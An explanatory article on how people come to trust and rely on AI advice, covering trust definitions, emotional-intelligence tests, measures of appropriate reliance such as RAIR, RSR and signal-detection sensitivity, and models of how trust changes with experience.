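# Emotional intelligence and trust in human–AI interaction

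## What trust, reliance and emotional intelligence mean

Research on trust in human–AI interaction studies how people decide whether to follow what an artificial intelligence (AI) system tells them. It draws on older research in psychology, on trust between colleagues, and in engineering, on how pilots, drivers and plant operators work with automatic controls. Emotional intelligence is, loosely, the skill of recognising and handling emotions. Many AI systems now converse warmly or sympathetically, which may affect how much people trust them. People who are good with emotions may also be better judges of when to follow an AI.

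In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether the skin lesions in 24 photographs were benign or malignant. For each photograph, the dermatologists marked a scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign", saw an AI system's rating, and could then keep or move their mark. The researchers told them that the AI was right about 80% of the time, and arranged for it to be wrong in 5 of the 24 cases. Afterwards, the dermatologists rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I believe in the system."

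The answers to those statements measure trust, which is an attitude. Moving the mark towards the AI's rating is reliance, which is a behaviour. The 19 right answers out of 24 are evidence of how trustworthy the system is, and they don't depend on how anyone feels about it.

In this experiment the three were only loosely connected. Trust accounted for 5.8% of the variation in how strongly participants relied on the advice. In 1,384 cases a dermatologist began with a wrong answer and the AI had the right one, and the dermatologist switched to the right answer in 139 of them (about 10%). In another 569 cases the dermatologist was right and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist gave up the right answer in 82 of them (about 14%). Overall accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%, while copying the AI every time would have scored 79%. Küper and colleagues counted marks near the middle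 of the scale as wrong, so some of the "wrong" first answers were hesitations, but the gap is still large.

### Trust, reliance and getting the match right

Much of this research uses the definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of trust between people and of trust in machines. The review defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions are necessary, because someone who already knows the answer, or who has nothing to lose by getting it wrong, doesn't need to trust anyone.

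Earlier researchers had variously defined trust as a belief, an intention and a behaviour. Lee and See defined it as an attitude, drawing on a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may think that doing so isn't worth the effort. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect what people do, regardless of how much they trust the machine. So a person who takes an AI's advice does not necessarily trust it, and a high score on a trust questionnaire is weak evidence of what someone will do when the AI disagrees with them.

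In their review, subtitled "Designing for appropriate reliance", Lee and See aimed to match trust to the machine rather than raise it. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They call it overtrust when it exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust when it falls short. They also define resolution, which is how finely trust varies with capability. A person with poor resolution trusts a very good system only slightly more than a mediocre one. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole.

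Specificity matters for advice because appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Trust that is calibrated only in general is not enough for this. A dermatologist who believed that the AI was right four times in five would have been well calibrated for the whole set of images but would not have known which five ratings to reject.

Parasuraman and Riley had already named both failures in a 1997 review of automation use, calling over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". They used a third term, "abuse", for designers and managers automating a task without regard to the effect on the people left working with it. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before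 it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they occur because designers set the alarm without considering how rare the dangerous condition is.

When a machine only gives advice, misuse takes the form of over-reliance, or following wrong advice, and disuse takes the form of under-reliance, or rejecting right advice. Both definitions depend on whether the advice turns out to be right, so even a sensible person will sometimes over-rely. Anyone who follows a system that is right 79% of the time, with no way to spot its errors, will follow its wrong advice too.

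This is why a general readiness to follow advice has to be kept apart from advice discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong. The dermatologists who trusted the AI more were more likely to accept its corrections when they had made a mistake. They were also more likely to abandon a correct answer when the AI was wrong. A trust score that rises along with both kinds of behaviour looks like a measure of readiness, and says little about discrimination. As a group, the participants did give slightly more weight to right advice than to wrong, so some discrimination was present. (The formulas that separate the two come with the measurement of reliance.)

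Some older evidence points the other way. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for low scorers, when the automation's reliability stayed constant. They suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using. The results from the dermatologists do not support this suggestion.

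### What trust rests on

Two people can trust the same adviser equally for different reasons. In *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, a study of 194 managers and professionals, McAllister (1995) distinguished trust based on beliefs about a colleague's reliability and dependability from trust based on mutual care and concern. These are usually called cognitive trust and affective trust. McAllister argued that colleagues generally need some cognitive trust before affective trust can develop. Affective trust can then outlast the evidence it started from, because people come to regard a colleague's good motives as settled and explain away later lapses.

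If the same holds for machines, users could keep trusting an AI that seems caring through a run of errors that ought to reduce their trust. McAllister's idea needs some adapting, since he meant concern that each party returns. With an AI, affective trust can only safely refer to the user's feeling of warmth or of being understood.

Users seem to mix the two. Schreibelmayr, Moradbakhti and Mara (2023), in *First impressions of a financial AI assistant*, showed 127 people a video of a fictitious banking assistant and asked them to describe it. Those who trusted it found it more competent, useful and understandable, and also more humanlike. Those who did not trust it focused on its dangers and how uncanny it seemed. The participants never used the assistant, so the study measured only their attitudes.

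The distinction between cognitive and affective trust is also problematic. Legood, van der Werff and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Empirical Literature…*, cite an earlier meta-analysis in which scores for the two kinds of trust correlated at 0.76, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall in exact proportion. They explain that affective trust, as usually defined, contains little affect. It covers what a person believes about the relationship, such as whether the other party would respond with care, but hardly touches on emotion or mood. Users may therefore give an AI a high affective trust score because they believe it is well-meaning, even if they feel little towards it. The distinction is worth keeping, but a finding that a warm manner raises "affective trust" and not "cognitive trust" needs checking against the questions participants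 were asked.

A second account of the grounds of trust comes from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. This places trust nearer to intention than Lee and See do. Trustworthiness, in their model, has three components:

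- Ability is skill within some particular domain. A person may trust a colleague with a technical analysis and not with an important customer.
- Benevolence is the other party's wish to do one good, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity is adherence to principles that one finds acceptable.

Any of these can be missing while the others are present. A mentor may be highly able and known for integrity but have no particular attachment to a junior colleague, who will then hesitate to admit a mistake.

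Ability applies easily to software. Benevolence and integrity fit badly because they concern motives and principles, and Mayer, Davis and Schoorman restricted their definition of trust to parties whom the truster perceives as acting "with volition". Lee and See replaced the three grounds with performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). They argue that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. On this view, judging an AI adviser's benevolence means asking whether the company behind it gains from advice that does not serve the user. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, still find that benevolence and integrity "sit uneasily" with software.

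However, because trust depends on what the user perceives, a user may trust an AI because it seems kind, even if kindness is the wrong thing to look for in it. Lee and See observed in 2004 that people may attribute motives to machines as these take on human characteristics such as speech, and conversational AI now has many such characteristics.

People do not treat machines exactly as they treat each other. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some believed they were handing it to another operator and others to an automatic controller, but it was the same controller in both cases. Trust predicted the decision to delegate more strongly when participants thought they were dealing with a machine. When they thought they were dealing with a person, the decision also depended on how trustworthy they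 believed they appeared. Researchers can use findings about trust between people to form hypotheses about trust in AI, but they need to test each one.

### Two kinds of emotional intelligence

The psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer introduced emotional intelligence as a scientific concept in 1990. The 1997 version of their model has four branches: perceiving emotions accurately, using them to help thinking, understanding them, and managing them in oneself and others. In this model, emotional intelligence is an ability, like verbal or spatial reasoning, so a test of it needs right and wrong answers.

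The best-known test is the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test, or MSCEIT. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, 2025) describes its latest version. Test-takers name the emotion on a face in a short video, or pick the task that a person in a given mood would do well. They also judge how someone's feelings might change after an event, and which response in a short story would produce a particular emotional result.

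Such answers are harder to score than arithmetic. The original MSCEIT polled experts separately, and a test-taker who chose an answer favoured by 81% of them earned 0.81 of a point. Critics objected that this kind of consensus scoring rewards conformity. For the new version, eight psychologists consulted summaries of the research, discussed each question and tried to agree on an answer, and the developers dropped the questions where they could not. This is an improvement, but the answer key still depends on a small group's reading of the literature.

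K. V. Petrides developed the trait model of emotional intelligence with Adrian Furnham. *Emotional Intelligence*, a chapter in Noba's online psychology textbook, explains that the model treats emotional intelligence as a set of perceived abilities and personality traits. The model's tests are questionnaires in which people rate themselves. The questions have no right answers, so a person who reads faces poorly but believes they read them well can get a high score.

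Scores from self-report questionnaires and ability tests of emotional intelligence correlate weakly, and in some studies hardly at all. This may be because judging one's own emotional skill accurately takes some skill. In research on AI, a result from a self-report questionnaire therefore cannot substitute for one from an ability test, even when both papers have "emotional intelligence" in the title. Neither measure covers theory of mind (inferring what others know, believe or want) or AI literacy, which are separate possible explanations for who uses AI well.

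A more basic objection is that emotional intelligence adds little to what general intelligence and personality already explain. The best reply concerns the ability model. If emotional intelligence were only general intelligence applied to feelings, a single factor should explain people's scores on both emotion and reasoning tests. Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren (2019), in *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence*, gave 830 people three emotion tests and two reasoning tests, and found that the single-factor model fitted the scores poorly. A model that treated emotional intelligence as a distinct broad ability beneath general intelligence fitted well. An earlier study of 688 students had the same result with the MSCEIT. Evans and colleagues used different tests, so the result is unlikely to be specific to the MSCEIT.

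The emotion tests measure something distinct from reasoning, but the two overlap. The emotion tests correlated at 0.50 with each other on average, and at 0.38 with the reasoning tests. One emotion test also correlated at 0.50 with verbal reasoning. As evidence that this distinct ability is also useful, Mayer, Caruso and colleagues cite studies in which emotional intelligence improved predictions of school achievement, job performance and social relationships beyond what other kinds of intelligence predicted. The group has a commercial interest in the test: five of the paper's eight authors give its publisher as their affiliation. Mayer, Salovey and Caruso also receive royalties from the MSCEIT, according to the disclosures in *The Ability Model of Emotional Intelligence*.

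The part of the objection about personality applies most directly to the trait model, which includes personality traits in what it measures. So a study that links emotional intelligence to wise use of AI should show that the link remains after controlling for reasoning ability and personality.

The relation between emotional intelligence and trust in AI involves three separate questions. Does an AI's apparent emotional skill change how far people trust it and follow its advice? Are users with more emotional skill better at telling good advice from bad? Can training in emotional skill improve how people rely on AI?

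## How appropriate reliance is measured

When a person and an AI give the same answer, the person may have taken the AI's advice or may have reached the answer alone. To tell these cases apart, most researchers have participants answer a question, see the AI's advice, and then give a final answer. Psychologists had long used this method to study advice between people, calling it the "judge-advisor system", with the participant as the judge. In a one-step study, the advice appears with the question and researchers record only a final answer.

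### Eight possible outcomes

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible combinations. In an invented example, users A and B each answer 100 yes-or-no questions with help from an AI that is right on 80 of them. Before seeing the advice, each user is right on 50 of those 80 questions and on 12 of the 20 that the AI gets wrong. Both users keep every answer that the AI agrees with. They differ only in how they handle the 42 disagreements, in which the AI is right 30 times and the user 12 times.

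| Own answer | AI advice | Final answer | What happened | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Agreement, kept | 50 | 50 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Agreement, abandoned | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Mistake corrected | 18 | 24 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right advice rejected | 12 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong advice rejected | 7 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right answer given up | 5 | 9 |
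| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Shared mistake, kept | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Shared mistake, abandoned | 0 | 0 |

User A gets 75% of the final answers right and user B gets 77%, but B is worse at telling good advice from bad. B switches to the AI's answer in 80% of the disagreements where the AI is right and 75% of those where it is wrong. A switches in 60% and 42%, respectively. B scores higher because the AI is usually right when they disagree, so switching often usually improves the score.

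If A had followed the AI in the same number of disagreements but chosen them at random, A's expected accuracy would have been about 72%. A's judgement about which advice to take therefore added about three percentage points. The same calculation for B gives 76%, so B's judgement added about one point. Both users would have done better to copy the AI every time, which gives 80%. Perfect discrimination would have given 92%, leaving only the eight errors that user and AI share.

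B's lead also depends on the AI being accurate. If the AI were right in only half of the 42 disagreements and both users kept switching at the same rates, A would get about 25 right and B about 22.

### Counting good and bad switches

Final accuracy hides the difference between A and B. The most common remedy comes from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, who proposed two rates:

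- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of initially wrong answers that the person corrects after right advice. It is 18 out of 30, or 60%, for A and 80% for B.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of initially right answers that the person keeps after wrong advice. It is 7 out of 12, or 58%, for A and 25% for B.

Both rates leave out the four outcomes in which the person and the AI agree at the start. If the person keeps the shared answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on their own first judgement. If they switch to a different answer, reliance on either one can't explain the change.

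Subtracting RAIR from 100% gives the rate of under-reliance among the disagreements (40% for A, 20% for B), and subtracting RSR from 100% gives the rate of over-reliance (42% for A, 75% for B). In practice, people can't achieve a perfect score on both, because they can learn to recognise AI errors that follow a pattern but not those that are random.

The two rates need to be read together. In the experiment that introduced them, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. In the group that received plain advice, RSR was 72% and RAIR was 30%. Participants therefore switched after wrong advice 28% of the time and after right advice 30% of the time. They were generally reluctant to switch and hardly distinguished right advice from wrong, although the researchers took the high RSR as a sign that they could recognise wrong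 advice.

A single combined score can mislead in the other direction. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a score for appropriate reliance rose by two to four percentage points when the AI's advice came with explanations. Yet participants overrode wrong advice no more often than before (38% of the time, against 40% without explanations), and the explanations did not help them tell right advice from wrong. Their behaviour had shifted slightly from A's towards B's. In an experiment reported in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples were associated with higher RAIR and lower RSR. These differences would partly cancel out in an average of the two rates.

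Counting switches works for answers that are either one thing or another. For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far the person moved as a fraction of how far the advice was from their first answer:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| ÷ |advice − first answer|

Someone who values a house at £200,000, hears £300,000 from an AI and settles on £250,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. The weight is the change in the person's estimate divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice, so it is undefined when the two match. It also does not reflect the quality of the advice, so it measures only how readily people follow advice unless researchers compare the weights given to right and wrong advice.

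Measuring weights and counting switches can give different results. The dermatologists described earlier, who answered on a sliding scale, gave slightly more weight to right advice than to wrong advice, but when measured by switches, they were slightly worse than chance at telling the two apart. A small move along the scale adds to the weight but counts as a switch only if it changes the answer from one diagnosis to another.

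Researchers can also measure reliance by degree when the advice comes in conversation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to answer 30 reasoning questions and rate their confidence in each answer. The participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers recorded whether the AI had persuaded each person, and how far the person's confidence had moved towards the answer the AI argued for.

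### Separating sensitivity from bias

RAIR and RSR both change when a person becomes more willing to follow advice, even if the person gets no better at judging it. Signal detection theory measures this willingness separately from the ability to judge advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to disagreements with an AI. Following right advice counts as a hit, and following wrong advice counts as a false alarm. The hit rate H therefore equals RAIR, and the false-alarm rate F is 100% minus RSR.

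The theory assumes that each piece of advice gives the person some impression of being right, stronger or weaker, and that the person follows it when the impression passes a threshold. Right advice tends to make a stronger impression than wrong advice, but the two overlap. Two numbers then describe the person:

- sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- bias, c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity measures how far apart right and wrong advice are in the person's impressions, and is 0 when the person can't tell them apart. Bias is the position of the threshold. It is negative when the person leans towards accepting advice and positive when they lean towards rejecting it.

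For user A, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.42) is −0.21, so sensitivity is 0.46 and bias is close to zero. For user B, sensitivity is 0.17 and bias is −0.76, so B discriminates less and gives in more, as the example suggested.

If A kept the same sensitivity but became readier to follow the AI, A could reach at most about 80%, which is no better than copying the AI's answers. With a sensitivity of 2 and a well-placed threshold, A would reach about 86%. A person with weak discrimination gains mainly by deferring to a good AI, and can't do noticeably better than the AI alone without learning to recognise its errors.

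The best threshold depends on the AI and on the stakes. Berger and colleagues show that a neutral bias works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, and that leaning towards the advice helps when the AI is more accurate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people check AI output, treats over-reliance as a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes and blanket suspicion as one that is too strict. In the example, A's record is better than B's, despite A's lower accuracy, if being talked out of a right answer does more than one and a half times as much harm as leaving a mistake uncorrected.

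Berger and colleagues applied the method to results from ten existing datasets. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake and scored 51% on their own, while the AI scored 87%. They had low sensitivity and took too little advice. Taking more would have raised their accuracy considerably, even without better sensitivity. In another, people judged whether book reviews were positive or negative and scored 88%, while the AI scored 84%. Their bias was already close to neutral, so the main room for improvement was in sensitivity. Accuracy scores alone would not have shown that the two groups needed different help.

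A participant may meet only four or five pieces of wrong advice in a whole experiment and reject all of them. Sensitivity then can't be calculated, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends a standard correction, which adds half a case to each count before working out the rates. Even with the correction, an estimate of one person's sensitivity from so few cases is rough, which is a problem for any study that tries to link individual sensitivity to a trait such as emotional intelligence.

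### Relying the wrong amount, or on the wrong cases

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) start from a contradiction in how researchers had described their results. In many experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed the advice more. Yet when researchers look at individual errors, they often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests people should have followed it less.

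Guo and colleagues resolve this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker, who sees the same information and chooses between the person's first answer and the AI's. Their method uses four scores, which can be in money or any other payoff as well as in accuracy:

1. The baseline is the better of the person alone and the AI alone. In the example the person scores 62% and the AI 80%, so the baseline is 80%.
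2. The benchmark is the score of the ideal decision-maker. If the information is good enough to sort every case correctly, this is 92%.
3. The constrained benchmark is the best score open to somebody who follows the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but picks the best cases in which to do so.
4. The last is the person's actual score.

The reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, and it comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained benchmark and the actual score, and it comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

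User A followed the AI in 23 of the 42 disagreements. Somebody who followed it in 23 well-chosen cases would have corrected 23 mistakes and kept all 12 right answers, for a score of 85%. A therefore lost 7 points by following too seldom and 10 by choosing the wrong cases. User B followed the AI 33 times. The best use of 33 switches corrects all 30 mistakes and gives up 3 right answers, for 89%. B lost 3 points by following slightly too often and 12 by choosing badly. (Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the distance between baseline and benchmark, here 12 points, so that they can compare experiments.)

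In this framework, "over-reliance" means following the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, rather than accepting wrong advice on a single occasion. A person who sensibly follows advice that was likely to be right therefore isn't over-relying if it turns out to be wrong. The definition also keeps errors in proportion, because following the AI when it was only slightly less likely than the person to be right reduces the expected payoff very little.

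The framework changed the interpretation of some earlier experiments when Guo and colleagues applied it to their data. Gagan Bansal and colleagues had given people AI help with questions from a law school admission test, and suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from people failing to tell when to follow the AI, so lowering their general trust in it would have helped little. In the hotel-review experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, the benchmark was barely above the AI's own score. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the human answers, so the experiment was unlikely to show a person and an AI outperforming the AI alone.

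The framework's weak point is its benchmark, because nobody knows exactly how much the information on the screen reveals about each case. When every case is different, as with reviews or legal questions, Guo and colleagues can only estimate upper and lower limits for the benchmark. The upper limit, such as the 92% in the example, assumes the ideal decision-maker knows the outcome of every case, which makes the discrimination loss look larger than any real person could repair. They repeated their analysis with the lower limit and reached the same conclusions. The framework also assumes a choice between two answers, so it does not cover people who settle on a number in between.

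### Rival definitions

Researchers have not agreed on which of these measures to use. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and found three views of what it is.

Ten of the studies took what the review calls the traditional view, which considers only the advice and the final answer. On yes-or-no questions, its score for appropriate reliance is the same as final accuracy, so it would rank B above A. Another ten took the "appropriateness" view of Schemmer and colleagues, using RAIR and RSR. Two took a "dominance" view, from work by Federico Cabitza and colleagues, which is based on whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful. It covers all eight outcomes, but its labels are confusing. Following the AI's advice to correct one's own mistake counts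 as "beneficial over-reliance", though most other researchers would call it appropriate.

The choice of definition makes a large difference even to a quantity as basic as the over-reliance rate:

| Over-reliance rate | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice matching the final answer, out of all wrong advice | 65% | 85% |
| Right answers given up, out of right answers that met wrong advice | 42% | 75% |
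| Right answers given up, out of all disagreements | 12% | 21% |

Only the top row includes the eight mistakes that user and AI shared from the start, which the AI did not cause. The bottom row follows the formula in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review. It mixes in disagreements where the AI was right and over-reliance was impossible, so the rate falls as the AI improves even if the person behaves no differently. An over-reliance rate of 12% in one paper and 65% in another may therefore describe identical behaviour. (The same appendix prints the weight of advice upside down, with the person's movement at the bottom of the fraction.)

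The choice of participants and AI also limits these experiments. Seven of the 22 studies used a simulated AI, and 20 used lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. Many of the tasks had nothing to do with the participants' expertise. People who know little about a subject have few ways to spot a wrong answer, so low discrimination in such a study may reflect the task more than a general weakness in how people use AI. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, for example, participants got only about 55% right before they saw any advice, and guessing would give 50%.

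All these measures also need a right answer to score against. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that this restricts the measures to well-defined problems. They imagine a hiker at a fork in foggy weather, with a storm coming. An AI correctly identifies the left path as the shorter one and recommends it. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and is injured. The measures above would count this as appropriate reliance, because the AI was right about which path was shorter. But path length was perhaps the wrong question, and waiting or turning back might have been wiser than taking either path.

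Benk and Sokol apply the same objection to Guo and colleagues' framework, which they say works only once the decision problem is settled. They accept that measures of reliance are useful for such problems, and admit that judging a decision by its process instead of its outcome is difficult. The objection therefore limits where the measures apply but does not undermine their use there. It matters most for personal advice, such as a chatbot telling someone to forgive a friend, because nobody can mark that advice right or wrong. Emotional skill would also seem most relevant in these conversations.

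### Whether answering first changes the result

RAIR, RSR and the measures built on them require people to give their own answer before they see the AI's advice. Answering first may change how they use that advice. In earlier work by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, asking people to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's reduced over-reliance, so some researchers recommend it as a safeguard.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found the opposite. They recruited 300 people online and asked them to imagine working in a university's student support office. Each participant saw the records of 15 students and predicted who would graduate and who would drop out. A simulated AI also gave a prediction for each student, and four of its predictions were wrong. About half the participants saw the AI's prediction straight away, while the rest answered first and could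 revise their answer after seeing it. Those who answered first accepted significantly more of the AI's wrong predictions. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put effort into a case were more open to the AI's prediction.

The workflow also changed the effect of explanations, which were associated with higher trust ratings among people who answered before seeing the prediction but slightly lower ratings among those who saw it immediately. So a finding from a two-step experiment may not hold for a product that shows its advice immediately, as most chatbots do.

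The main result is uncertain because it rests on the same four wrong predictions for every participant, in an imaginary job with nothing at stake. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be rearrested found more mixed results. People who answered first came closer to the ideal amount of reliance but were slightly worse at choosing when to rely. Together, the studies show that answering first changes the reliance being measured, but not that it is reliably protective or harmful.

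### Why trust questionnaires are a poor substitute

A questionnaire avoids these complications because it needs neither a first answer nor an answer key, but its scores predict behaviour weakly. Spillner and colleagues compared trust ratings with how often participants agreed with the AI, and with how often they switched to its answer after disagreeing. Both correlations were 0.25, so trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in each behaviour. The dermatologists' trust in their AI accounted for almost the same share of the variation in their reliance.

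The two behavioural measures correlated with each other at 0.70, much more strongly than either did with trust. They are not interchangeable, though, because a person whose first answers happen to match the AI's will show a high rate of agreement without ever taking its advice. User A's final answers matched the AI's 81% of the time, but A switched in only 55% of the disagreements.

Other studies differ on how closely trust matches reliance. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with an AI, found an overall correlation of 0.43 between trust and following the AI's advice. But it also reports a negative correlation within each experimental group, so the overall figure is hard to interpret. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they had little trust in AI because it invents facts and is weak at mathematics, yet they relied on it heavily.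 The researchers attributed this to social factors that make an AI easier to approach than a human expert.

Behaviour can also change without a change in trust ratings. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, participants who received explanations corrected 39% of their mistakes after correct advice, compared with 30% for those who received no explanations. Average trust in the two groups was almost identical, at 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale.

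*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of AI, describes a validated three-question trust scale. Scores changed when researchers made a system more or less trustworthy, and they predicted how much people intended to rely on it. This makes the scale suitable for tracking attitudes, though people who intend to rely on a system may not actually do so.

Even if trust ratings perfectly predicted how often users switch to the AI's advice, they would not measure how well users tell good advice from bad. User B would report more trust than user A, but the ratings would not show that A was the better judge of advice.

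## How trust in an AI forms and changes with experience

People trust or distrust an AI to some degree before they use it, and experience then changes that. In a 2015 review of trust in automation, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir divided trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation in general. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as risk and time pressure. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system, first by reputation and then from using it. In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) argue that the layers interact, so the same error may affect one user far more than another.

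### Trust before experience

Some people's trust hardly responds to what a system does. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) analysed an experiment in which 39 people supervised four simulated drones. The drones flagged possible threats in their camera images with 70%, 80% or 90% reliability. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials, and four reported very low trust almost throughout. Guo and Yang suggest that a general propensity to trust automation may explain such differences, but did not test this.

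The evidence on situational trust is mixed. In an experiment reviewed by Fike and colleagues, Fahnenstich and colleagues found that high risk lowered trust in AI advice relative to human advice, though it affected people's actual reliance less. In *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, Han and Ko (2025) asked 189 South Korean adults with investing experience to read a recommendation for either a low-risk or a high-risk fund. The level of risk did not significantly affect their trust.

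Participants trusted an AI adviser more than certified experts, even though the recommendation was the same. Some read that the experts had made it, and others that a robo-adviser's algorithms had generated it. Average trust was 4.79 out of 7 for the AI and 4.44 for the experts. Nobody had seen either adviser perform, so the gap reflects what people already believed about AI and financial experts.

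Descriptions of an AI can change what people believe about it. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that consumers tend to avoid algorithmic advice because they assume that algorithms can't learn from mistakes. *Preventing algorithm aversion* reports five experiments with 1,167 people, in which participants used an algorithm more when it carried a "learning" label. Such a label can correct a false belief about the system as a whole, but it doesn't help people tell which answers are wrong. A warm or attentive manner also shapes first impressions without helping people spot errors. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, a small pilot by Heron and Lau (2026), people trusted a responsive robot more than a neutral one, although they did about equally well on the task with either.

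### A tally of successes and failures

Guo and Yang model the effect of experience as a running tally. One number, *a*, stands for the evidence that the system works, and another, *b*, for the evidence that it fails:

trust = a ÷ (a + b)

Each success adds a fixed amount to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed, possibly different, amount to *b*. The starting values represent disposition and prior expectations, and trust changes more slowly when they are larger.

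Suppose someone starts with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, which gives a trust of 0.80, and then sees an AI succeed eight times and fail twice. If each success adds 1 to *a* and each failure adds 1 to *b*, *a* becomes 16 and *b* becomes 4. Trust stays at 0.80, the AI's true success rate. If each failure adds 3 instead, *b* becomes 8 and trust falls to 16 ÷ 24, or 0.67.

Further experience makes this worse:

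| Outcomes seen (80% successes) | Trust if failures count once | Trust if failures count three times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Long run | 0.80 | 0.57 |

With experience, trust in an AI settles at rs ÷ (rs + (1 − r)f), where r is the AI's success rate, s is the weight of a success and f is the weight of a failure. This level equals the success rate only if the two weights are equal.

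Trust can fall sharply after an error even when a person gives successes and failures equal weight. For example, if trust is the share of successes and a person starts with 8 successes and 2 failures, one more success raises trust from 0.80 to 0.82, while one more failure lowers it to 0.73. The failure has four times the effect because it is the rarer event. To show that people overweight failures, researchers therefore have to estimate the weights themselves. Guo and Yang did this and found that failures had the larger weight for most participants. Their model predicted trust ratings with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models.

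This is decent evidence that bad experiences affect trust more than good ones, but not that the participants misjudged the drones. They rated the drones' reliability separately from their trust, and someone may know that a system is right 80% of the time and still trust it less than that. If missing a threat would do great harm, it makes sense to demand more reliability before relying on a drone.

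Trust can also rise when failures affect it more than successes do. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a paper on robot failures, describes a study in which people's trust in a robot grew over several sessions although its error rate stayed the same. In the example where a failure counts three times as much as a success, a user's trust would rise from 0.40 towards 0.57.

### Early and late errors

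The same paper describes work by Nesset and colleagues in which trust fell most after a robot's first failure and less after later ones. The tally model predicts this pattern. A failure that lowers a new user's trust from 0.80 to 0.73 would lower it only from 0.80 to 0.79 for a user who had already seen 100 outcomes.

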